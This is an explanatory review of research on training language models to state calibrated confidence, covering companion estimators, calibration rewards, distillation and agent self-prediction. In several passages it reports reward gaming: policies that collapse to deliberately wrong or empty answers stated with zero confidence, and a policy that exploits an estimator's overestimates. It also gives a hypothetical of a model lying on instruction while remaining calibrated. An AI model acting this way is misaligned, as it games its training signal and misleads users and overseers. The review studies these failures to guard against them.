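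In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, every training answer already has a grade. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* introduced CoCal in September 2026, a method that uses these grades to train a confidence estimator alongside the policy. Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics for 120 steps, with 256 questions per step and eight answers per question, produced 245,760 graded answers.

CoCal trains a small network, called the companion, to predict whether a policy's answer is correct. Its input is the policy's last-layer activations at the final token, joined to the average of the last-layer activations over the whole answer. The companion trains on answers in the order the policy wrote them, minimising squared error. It has its own parameters and never affects the policy, so the policy cannot learn to exploit its errors. It adds about 0.2 milliseconds per answer, but it needs access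 to the policy's activations.

Both of the training targets tried assign 0 to a wrong answer. The binary target assigns 1 to a correct answer, while the group target assigns it the fraction of the eight answers that were correct. The group target lowers confidence. If four of the eight answers are correct, the targets average 0.25 even though half the answers are right.

To test transfer between stages, they trained companions with the binary target on all answers up to step 40, 80 or 120 and applied each one to the policies from the other two steps. Across the six combinations, ECE ranged from 0.092 to 0.119 and AUROC from 0.869 to 0.893. When the companion and policy both came from step 120, ECE was 0.096 and AUROC was 0.896, so the mismatch worsened both measures only slightly at most.

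This is a mild test of policy shift. In three of the six combinations, the companion came from a later step, so its training data included answers from the stage it was tested on. The policy's accuracy also changed only moderately between steps 40 and 120, from 87% to 86% on MATH500 and from 39% to 47% on the 2024 AIME problems. A companion trained on only the first ten steps did well on the policy from step 40, with an ECE of 0.090, which is better evidence that somewhat outdated answers can be enough for training.

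The companion also transferred to policies trained by DCPO and RLCR, two methods that use reinforcement learning to improve a policy's stated confidence. It improved ECE and AUROC for the DCPO policies at all three stages and for the RLCR policy at step 40, but less consistently for later RLCR policies. The researchers suggest that RLCR changes the activations more because it trains the policy to reason about its uncertainty. The later policies may also have left less to improve, since the ECE of RLCR's stated confidence on the mathematics sets fell from 0.315 at step 40 to 0.097 at step 80.

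### Old answers against current ones

The most surprising result in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* is that CoCal did better than PostCal, an estimator trained only on the final policy's answers, with the same network, questions and number of answers. With binary targets, CoCal had an average ECE of 0.096 on five mathematics sets, compared with 0.120 for PostCal. On five sets of factual questions, companions trained on mathematics with group targets had an average ECE of 0.104 for CoCal and 0.176 for PostCal.

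The mathematics result is less certain because four of the five sets have only 30 to 45 questions, while the factual sets are much larger. The table gives the results with group targets on three of the factual sets, as CoCal / PostCal.

| Test set | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.7% | 0.352 / 0.344 | 0.037 / 0.143 |
| WebQuestions | 57.1% | 0.442 / 0.448 | 0.143 / 0.237 |
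| ComplexWebQuestions | 34.2% | 0.331 / 0.315 | 0.032 / 0.155 |

CoCal's training data contain more wrong answers because the policy made more mistakes early on, and the researchers suggest that this reduces overconfidence. That fits the mathematics results, where the policy was right 63.8% of the time and average confidence with binary targets was 0.644 for CoCal and 0.711 for PostCal. It does not explain the results in the table, because the two estimators have about the same average confidence there. PostCal gives some answers too much confidence and others too little, and these errors mostly cancel in its average.

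PostCal may also have had a disadvantage unrelated to the age of its answers, because it learned from the final policy's answers to questions that policy had already trained on. CoCal's answers came from the policy before it had trained on the question, which is closer to how the policy is used. A fairer test of current answers would sample them on questions new to the policy.

The comparison therefore weakens the view that only current answers are valid calibration data, at least for training an estimator. Old answers can give the estimator examples of errors that have become rare in training but still occur on new questions. The view still holds for measurement, because the researchers had to grade the current policy's answers to find out whether either estimator was calibrated.

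### Whether self-prediction has an advantage

CoCal reads activations that only the policy's owner can see. These may or may not contain more information about correctness than another model could infer. This question matters here because an outside estimator doesn't change when the policy does.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. When the estimators saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. When the estimators saw only the question, this advantage disappeared. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2%.

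If a model has no special advantage in predicting its own correctness, one estimator can serve many policies. Qwen3-8B was trained on graded answers from eight models and compared with estimators trained for a single target model. The table gives ECE / AUROC.

| Use | Estimator trained on that target | General estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, a new model | 0.026 / 0.853 | 0.017 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B, a new model | 0.022 / 0.876 | 0.029 / 0.877 |
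| TriviaQA, new questions | 0.023 / 0.895 | 0.105 / 0.896 |

The general estimator did well partly because it had eight times as much data as each specific one. It is more informative to compare its own results, which show that its calibration barely changed on a new model but its ECE rose to 0.105 on new questions. Its ranking was still as good as before, and a calibration map fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced ECE to 0.031.

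Information about which policy gave an answer still improved the estimator's predictions. One version was given the question, the chosen letter and the name of the model that chose it. Removing the name lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The name does not affect whether a given letter is correct, but it is useful evidence when the estimator cannot identify the correct letter itself. Including the full wording of an answer also improved the predictions, though fine-tuning that makes every answer sound assured could make the wording misleading.

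Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary test sets can hide a self-prediction advantage. They trained probes on the activations of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models read a question, before any answer was generated. On full test sets, probes trained on another model's activations generally predicted the target model's correctness about as well as probes trained on the target's own.

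Any two of the three models, however, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that detected only whether one model would succeed could therefore correctly predict another's success or failure on about 80% of factual questions, but would be wrong on the rest.

When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed, the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions. This advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onwards and was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. They found no advantage in mathematics at any layer. They suggest the factual signal reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a fact from memory.

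The result is good evidence that some private information exists, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information is in practice. On the selected questions, any sign that the second model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction about the first, which handicaps the outside probe. Those questions also make up only a fifth of the factual ones. Other kinds of self-prediction give mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data.

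Questions on which the old and new policies disagree may matter out of proportion to their number. If fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, the policies will disagree on exactly the questions whose answers depend on those facts. An outside estimator would be weakest on such questions, so a developer who uses one should include them in the sample for grading.

### The same answer presented as the model's own

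A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have written it, even when the text and the policy stay the same. In a June 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions and placed a proposed answer in either the model's turn or the user's. They tested all four options for each question, so many of the answers in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen.

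The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of the word "true", 18.1 for a stated percentage, and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the difference on the verbal scale was 46 points. The researchers call this ownership bias, and they also found it on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and in GPT-5.2, where the three differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Some of the gap may come from wording, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

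They suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which lowered ECE by an average of 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 for the three methods. For the stated percentage and the verbal scale, ECE fell by almost as much as confidence did, as expected if the new framing simply lowered an overconfident model's numbers. With this framing, the models' confidences in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average, although only one option can be correct.

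A calibration map fitted on answers in the user's turn would therefore be wrong for the same answers in the model's turn. Suppose a developer grades old answers, pastes them into the new policy's prompt to collect its confidence, and then applies the resulting map to answers the new policy has just written. The bias from changing turns adds to any error from policy shift. Presenting all answers in the user's turn, both when fitting the map and when using it, would remove the mismatch between turns.

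### Refreshing the estimator during training

CoCal's companion could use old answers partly because the policy was not trained to raise the companion's estimates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case, in which the estimator supplies the reward. Its method, LM2LM, trains a policy to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing each proposal requires a training run, so a second model, GPT-6 Sol, uses records of past experiments in its prompt to predict the gain. It estimates the improvement a training run would measure rather than the correctness of an answer, but its estimates go wrong in the way feedback covariate shift predicts.

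With a fixed set of 100 records, the estimator at first ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing. For example, it wrongly predicted that one kind of optimiser change would help the NanoChat family of models, when it did harm. The policy then increased the share of its NanoChat proposals that made this kind of change from 30% to 79%.

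LM2LM instead pauses training several times, runs real experiments on the current proposals that the estimator rates highest, and adds the results to its records. After the first refresh, the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. At step 128 the refreshed estimator still ranked 61% of pairs correctly. By then the two versions had trained different policies, but a test on identical proposals at step 96 gave similar results, 61% with the refreshed records and 46% with the original ones.

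Testing current proposals worked better than adding more original records only when the researchers tested the highest-rated ones. They compared three ways of adding 100 experiments to the 100 original records, and measured the average real gain of the resulting policy's proposals in thousandths of a bit per byte. The gain was 17.1 when they tested the highest-rated current proposals, 14.8 when they added 100 more records from the original collection, and 10.8 when they tested randomly chosen current proposals. Lin, Wang and colleagues explain that the highest-rated proposals include the overestimated ones that training is about to reinforce, which a random sample can miss.

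Proposals with the highest predictions are the best sample for correcting a confidence estimator, because they are more likely than others to be overestimates. But they are not a random sample of what the policy writes, so a developer who refreshes an estimator with them would also need to grade some randomly chosen answers from the current policy to measure the estimator's calibration.

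## Confidence trained on the policy's own answers

A developer can also train the policy itself, rather than a separate estimator, to state its confidence in each answer it has just written. All the training answers are then on-policy, but confidence still has to carry over from one version of the policy to the next, because each update that changes the policy's answers also changes how often they are right.

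### A reward for being right and for stating the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

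Ordinary RLVR pays only the z. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the policy maximizes its expected reward by also choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

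That second property is not guaranteed. A policy can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, so the reward for correctness has to outweigh the gain in Brier score from doing this. The table shows the expected reward when the policy states q = p for RLCR, a version of RLCR with log loss in place of the Brier score, and the Brier score alone.

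| Chance of being correct | RLCR | Correctness with log loss | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues give a general condition for preventing such incentives. Suppose a correct answer adds λ to the reward, and stating confidence p subtracts S(p, 1) if the answer is right and S(p, 0) if it is wrong. At any given p, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as for a wrong one only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For log loss, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches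 0. Raising λ from 1 to 5 would lower the break-even chance of success from about 65% to about 2%, but no finite λ would lower it to zero.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which a model predicts the next draw from a lottery with five outcomes. The prompt allowed models to give an invalid answer if they were really unsure. The model trained with log loss learned to give that answer with a confidence of 0 on nearly every task, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not offer this option, the log-loss model did not collapse and had an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Training on the Brier score alone did cause a collapse there, to empty answers with a confidence of 0, so the model had an ECE of zero even though it got nothing right.

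The proof assumes the policy can compute each answer's p. In practice, the policy maximises its average reward over the training questions and must give the same confidence to all answers it cannot distinguish. That confidence can be wrong for a different mix of questions, as in the geography and law example. The reward does not determine the confidence for kinds of question absent from training.

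### Results on familiar and new questions

The main experiment used the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the set would include questions the model could not reliably answer. They tested on questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained two classifiers, each a full copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model, to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct.

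| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, classifier trained with log loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, classifier trained with squared error | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
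| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model stated a confidence close to 1 almost everywhere, which is why its AUROC is 0.50. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA while losing less than a point of accuracy. Its ECE was low even though the mix of questions changed between training, where most questions lacked needed paragraphs, and testing, where none did. On the other six datasets, RLCR was still the best method, but its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Its ECE there was only 0.03 lower than the better classifier's, although its AUROC was clearly higher.

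These averages combine very different results from different datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, even the RLVR model's usual confidence of 85–100% looked well calibrated.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written discussion of uncertainty. The RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere when it was told to skip the discussion. The RLVR model's ECE fell only to 0.34 and 0.39 when it was asked to include one. A reward that gives half a point for abstaining, similar to the threshold grading described earlier, teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above one half, and it left an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA.

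The researchers trained the same base model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three mathematics sets, RLVR had an ECE of 0.26 and an accuracy of 72.9%, while RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%. The classifiers matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. On five non-mathematical datasets, ECE was 0.49 for RLVR, 0.25 for RLCR, and 0.27 and 0.33 for the two classifiers.

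A version of RLCR that began with supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest ECE on mathematics (0.08) and elsewhere (0.18). But its accuracy outside mathematics was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised its accuracy to 49.8%, but also raised its ECE to 0.21.

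The starting model affects how close training comes to the theoretical optimum. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

RLCR gives a confidence for one answer and does not specify how the remaining probability is divided among other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the reward to a set of answers with a confidence for each. If only one answer can be correct, a format reward keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 1. On a medical dataset where a patient's symptoms can fit several diagnoses, the model trained this way listed more acceptable diagnoses per patient than three separate samples from the single-answer model (0.77 against 0.65), but its first answer was correct less often (43% against 55%).

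### The cost in accuracy

The theorem shows that the most accurate policy also earns the highest RLCR reward, but training may not reach that policy. In later comparisons, RLCR often produced lower accuracy than ordinary RLVR. Most of these comparisons used GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics once with each reward and asked both models for their confidence. Accuracy averaged over five test sets was 57.4% for GRPO and 56.5% for RLCR. RLCR scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than GRPO on the three easier sets, but 4.2 points lower on AIME 2025 and 7.2 points lower on AIME 2024. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger loss is about two problems. In programming, RLCR also lost more accuracy on harder problems. It scored 5.3 and 3.0 points lower than GRPO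 on two sets where GRPO solved about 30% of the problems, and 1.3 points lower on one where GRPO solved 94%.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy for the same model, which scored 65.8% on science questions with RLCR and 74.5% with GRPO. Puri and colleagues' single-answer RLCR model was five points more accurate than their RLVR model on the medical dataset, but two points less accurate on both HotpotQA and programming.

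The reward may explain why performance might suffer most on hard questions. A correct answer stated with confidence q receives 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q², a difference of 2q. That difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.4 at 0.2, which is less than half the RLVR reward for a correct answer. As a model learns to state low confidence on hard questions, the extra reward for solving them therefore shrinks. Algorithms that divide rewards by their spread within each group would cancel much of this effect, so it is only a possible explanation.

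Ma and colleagues prove that for an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy points partly against the update that most improves calibration, as long as the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This doesn't show that the conflict is fundamental, because they hold the model's success rate fixed when they differentiate the calibration loss, and an overconfident model can also improve its calibration by getting more answers right. Under the proof's assumptions, a small step towards accuracy raises average confidence by Δ times as much as it raises accuracy, where Δ is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, the step never widens the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the experiments are better evidence of a trade-off than the proof is.

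Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive −|q − t|, where the target t is a weighted average of this answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of the eight sampled answers to the question that were correct. A mask stops each reward from affecting the other part's tokens.

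On the mathematics sets, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. RLCR's ECE was 0.139, and GRPO's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372. When the researchers removed the separation between DCPO's two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. When they instead trained on off-policy answers, accuracy was 56.3% and ECE was 0.223.

Training on the target with absolute error can make a model overconfident. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training gives the right confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but absolute error is not one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some question and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is 0.85 when the model is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The confidence that minimises the expected absolute error is 0.85, which is 15 percentage points too high. Minimising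 the expected squared error would give 0.70.

Separate rewards still update the same weights. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, CoCal's confidence network has its own weights, and the policy used with it ended 9.9 points more accurate than RLCR and 5.0 points more accurate than DCPO.

### Distillation from a teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, but with more detailed feedback than a reward. The student writes a response, a teacher computes probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues studied in April 2026, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. That information is a worked demonstration from the dataset in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) and a successful answer from the current batch in self-distillation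 policy optimization (SDPO).

If the student also states its confidence, it learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities for the confidence tokens. Suppose the student can solve a problem 40% of the time, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, solves it 98% of the time. The teacher's confidence of 0.98 may be right for the teacher, but the deployed student will not have the solution and should state 0.40. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the teacher's extra information helps predict correctness, no function of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's confidence. They also prove that if developers choose information that helps the teacher, the teacher's success rate is on average higher than the student's.

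The fault lies in the demonstration used in the SDFT prompts, not in giving the teacher extra information. The demonstration ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher can copy a high number regardless of what the student wrote. If the teacher instead compared the student's answer with the solution, it could assign a confidence of 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. A student that fitted these correctness labels with a proper scoring rule would learn its own success rate.

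Zhang and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), replaces that number. For each question, the current student answers K times without seeing the solution, and an automatic check finds the fraction that are correct. This fraction replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt, and distillation then runs as before. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so CaOPD adds little computation there. Eight samples were enough in the experiments. An estimate from eight samples has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, but it is unbiased, so the errors tend to average out over many questions.

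The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | +58.7 | +48.1 | −11.8 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | +32.4 | +32.0 | −0.7 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science questions | +49.3 | +43.0 | +8.1 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | +36.7 | +30.5 | +17.0 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

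Ordinary distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight cases, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as making overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose to as much as 0.996, but accuracy rose by more. Distillation still left most of the models very overconfident, and CaOPD corrected much of this with little or no loss of accuracy. With SDPO, for instance, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions was 80.6% without CaOPD and 80.3% with it.

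CaOPD left Olmo overconfident on both tasks, by up to 22.7 points. One possible reason is that the sampled success rates come from training questions, where accuracy may rise faster than on new ones. The average gap can also make the method look better calibrated than it is. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the gap after SDFT with CaOPD was less than one point, but the ECE was 0.228, so large errors in both directions were cancelling out.

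CaOPD also differs from RLCR in that it sets the same target confidence for every answer to a question: how often the policy gets that question right. If the policy answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40% of the time, and Paris is correct, the target is 0.6 for both answers. RLCR rewards higher confidence for "Paris" than for "Lyon" if the policy can tell which is more likely to be right.

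### Agents that predict their own success

An agent that acts over many steps needs to estimate the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, not only whether its last action was correct. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state this probability at every step. The study used three simulated environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The label for each step is the outcome of the whole attempt.

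In the first set of experiments, the model learned from recorded attempts by its untrained version. It received one reward for choosing the recorded action and another for stating a confidence that matched the recorded outcome. On new recordings, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. But a simple predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed what those two variables could explain, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the model had learned something beyond step number and output length.

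All these recordings are of the untrained agent, so they test whether the trained model can predict that agent's success. The trained model's own success may differ from it once the model acts differently.

The live experiments trained and tested the agent on its own attempts, with six attempts per task in training. Their results can't be compared directly with those of the recorded method because the two used different tests. In ALFWorld, Hathidara compared four calibration rewards based on the Brier score, two of which are shown in the table. One adds a bonus for keeping confidence away from 0 and 1. The other gives successes and failures equal weight and adds a reward for spread around the group's average confidence.

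| ALFWorld agent | Average confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps | Average confidence, first three steps | ECE, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.477 | 0.277 |
| Brier score, bonus for middle values | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.051 |
| Balanced Brier score, bonus for spread | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.133 |

Which reward is better depends on which steps the evaluation includes. The agents succeeded in about 20% of attempts, and about 20% of the first three steps came from successful attempts. Only about 5% of all steps did, because failed attempts run longer. The first reward is therefore better for a controller that decides early whether to hand a task to a person, even though its ECE over all steps is twice as high.

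Much of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning that success is rare. An agent that always stated 5.7%, the untrained agent's success rate over all steps, would have a Brier score of about 0.054, and the four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents did learn to rank early steps better. Their AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control trained only to use the right format.

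The improvement was mostly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, none of the four rewards produced a clear gain in ALFWorld. TextWorld showed a gain in the first few steps, but the control experiment could not establish that the calibration reward caused it.

### A target that moves with the policy

During live training, the correct confidence changes whenever the policy's success rate does. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points with each update, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence then settles 2 points below accuracy until accuracy stops rising. If each update closed only a hundredth of the gap, the lag would grow towards 20 points.

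The ALFWorld run shows that confidence can also lag because it starts too high. The agent's success rate hardly changed, but with the first reward in the table, its average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.29 halfway through the 120 rounds of training and to about 0.15 by the end. Stopping early would have left it far too confident. In TextWorld, the success rate that confidence had to match rose from 15% to 26%.

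Zhang and colleagues deal with this by sampling new answers during training and recalculating the success rates from them. Damani and colleagues suggest that constantly adapting to an improving policy may even help RLCR's confidence generalise, though they did not test this separately.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction in 2020. It arises when a predictor affects the distribution on which it will be judged, as when a bank's estimate of default risk sets an interest rate that makes default more likely. Write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution it produces:

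θ* minimises the expected loss of θ over D(θ*).

Retraining a performatively stable model on fresh data would change nothing. A performatively optimal model has the parameters θ that minimise loss over D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying θ, so its loss can also be lower because deploying it makes the world easier to predict.

For a language model, D(θ) consists of the questions, the policy's answers to them, and their correctness labels. At a stable point, the policy's stated confidence matches the success rate of its current answers, and another round of training changes neither the answers nor the confidence. The parallel with the bank is only partial, because most of the change in D(θ) comes from training the policy to answer better, not from the confidence it states. But training the confidence can also change the answers when both depend on the same weights.

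Suppose that training the model to state an average confidence c gives it an accuracy of 0.70 − 0.2c. If its confidence starts at 0.70, its accuracy is 0.56. Retraining it to state 0.56 changes its accuracy to 0.588, and retraining it to state 0.588 changes its accuracy to 0.582. Confidence and accuracy soon meet at the stable point, about 0.583. If accuracy moved by more than one point for each point of confidence, retraining would move them away from the stable point instead. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem similarly requires that the distribution not react too strongly to the model. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it offers no guarantee here.

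The difference between stability and optimality explains the collapse under the Brier score alone. When that reward acts on the whole response, the policy can lower its loss by changing its answers, because answers that are always wrong are perfectly predictable. When Damani and colleagues applied the same reward only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence, the confidence had to fit whatever answers the policy gave. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08. DCPO and CaOPD also treat the success rate as given when they update the confidence, so their target is a stable point. RLCR's reward also acts on the answers, which is safe in theory because its correctness term rewards accurate answers more than predictable failures.

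A stable point is specific to one set of training questions, and training on new ones can move it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT and CaOPD, then tested it on chemistry questions, where its ECE was 0.358. Further training on chemistry with the same method lowered the ECE to 0.126. When they used SDFT without CaOPD for both stages, the final ECE was 0.513.

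## What a claim that a model is honest about its confidence can rest on

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy, as RLCR did on HotpotQA. A developer might then describe the model as honest about what it knows. That description runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- Calibration: the stated confidence matches accuracy over a named reference distribution.
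- Faithful expression: the stated confidence matches the model's own uncertainty, as its repeated samples or internal states reveal it.
- Sincerity: the model asserts what it believes.

### Each claim without the others

A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but it may still lie and misreport its own uncertainty. Suppose it knows the answers to 100 questions about consumer products, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asks it to favour one company. It gives false answers to 30 of the questions and states 70% confidence in all 100. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, although 30 of its answers are lies. It would also give the same answers every time, so "70%" does not express any uncertainty of its own.

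If the same model said 100% each time, its confidence would match its samples, but it would be 30 points overconfident and still lying.

A third model has no such instructions and is often uncertain. For each question, the answer it gives appears in 60% of its samples, and 60% of its answers are correct, but it always states its confidence as 95%, however the request is worded.

| Model | Calibrated | Faithful to its samples | Sincere |
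|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on 30 questions, says 70% | Yes | No | No |
| Lies on 30 questions, says 100% | No | Yes | No |
| Often unsure, always says 95% | No | No | Yes, on one definition |

The last entry depends on what counts as the model's belief about its own reliability. "95%" is sincere if the belief is whatever the model outputs when nothing pushes it towards another answer, but not if the belief is the 60% agreement among its samples.

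Faithful expression and calibration can also conflict. Take a group of answers with average stated confidence s, average own confidence u, and accuracy a. Then

|s − a| ≤ |s − u| + |u − a|.

A model that faithfully expresses a calibrated internal signal is calibrated. But if the internal signal u is 0.9 and the model's accuracy a is 0.7, the model cannot be both faithful, which requires stating 0.9, and calibrated, which requires stating 0.7. Training that rewards calibration pushes it towards stating 0.7. That number would serve most users better, but it is a forecast of the model's accuracy, not a report of the model's uncertainty.

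### Measuring faithful expression

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score that needs no correct answers. It compares two numbers for each assertion in a response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only from the response. Confidence is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that do not contradict it. A judge model estimates the decisiveness and looks for contradictions. For a response with n assertions,

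faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose 14 of the 20 samples are consistent with the answer "1961" to a question about a birth year. An unhedged "1961" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.7. A hedged answer that readers take to mean 70% scores 1, whether or not the year is right.

The researchers averaged the score over ten equally weighted confidence bins to compare models that are unsure to different degrees. A model that always answers decisively then scores about 0.5. Three Gemini and two GPT models never hedged when given an ordinary prompt, and scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Asking them to express uncertainty helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples of good hedging. The models' hedges correlated only weakly with their confidence.

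Those models are old now, but later studies still use the score. Like ECE, it can reward a model for expressing the same confidence every time. A model that said "there is about an even chance" after every answer would have an average gap of 0.25 and a score of 0.75, higher than any result in the study. The score also leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) keeps that exclusion, so a model gets no credit for declining when it is unsure.

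*MetaFaith* (2025) computed ECE and Brier scores for the models' own confidence and also measured how faithfully their wording expressed it, which covers both terms on the right of the inequality. This seems the better design because an overconfident statement may come from an overconfident internal signal or from wording that doesn't match a well-calibrated one, and the two problems need different remedies.

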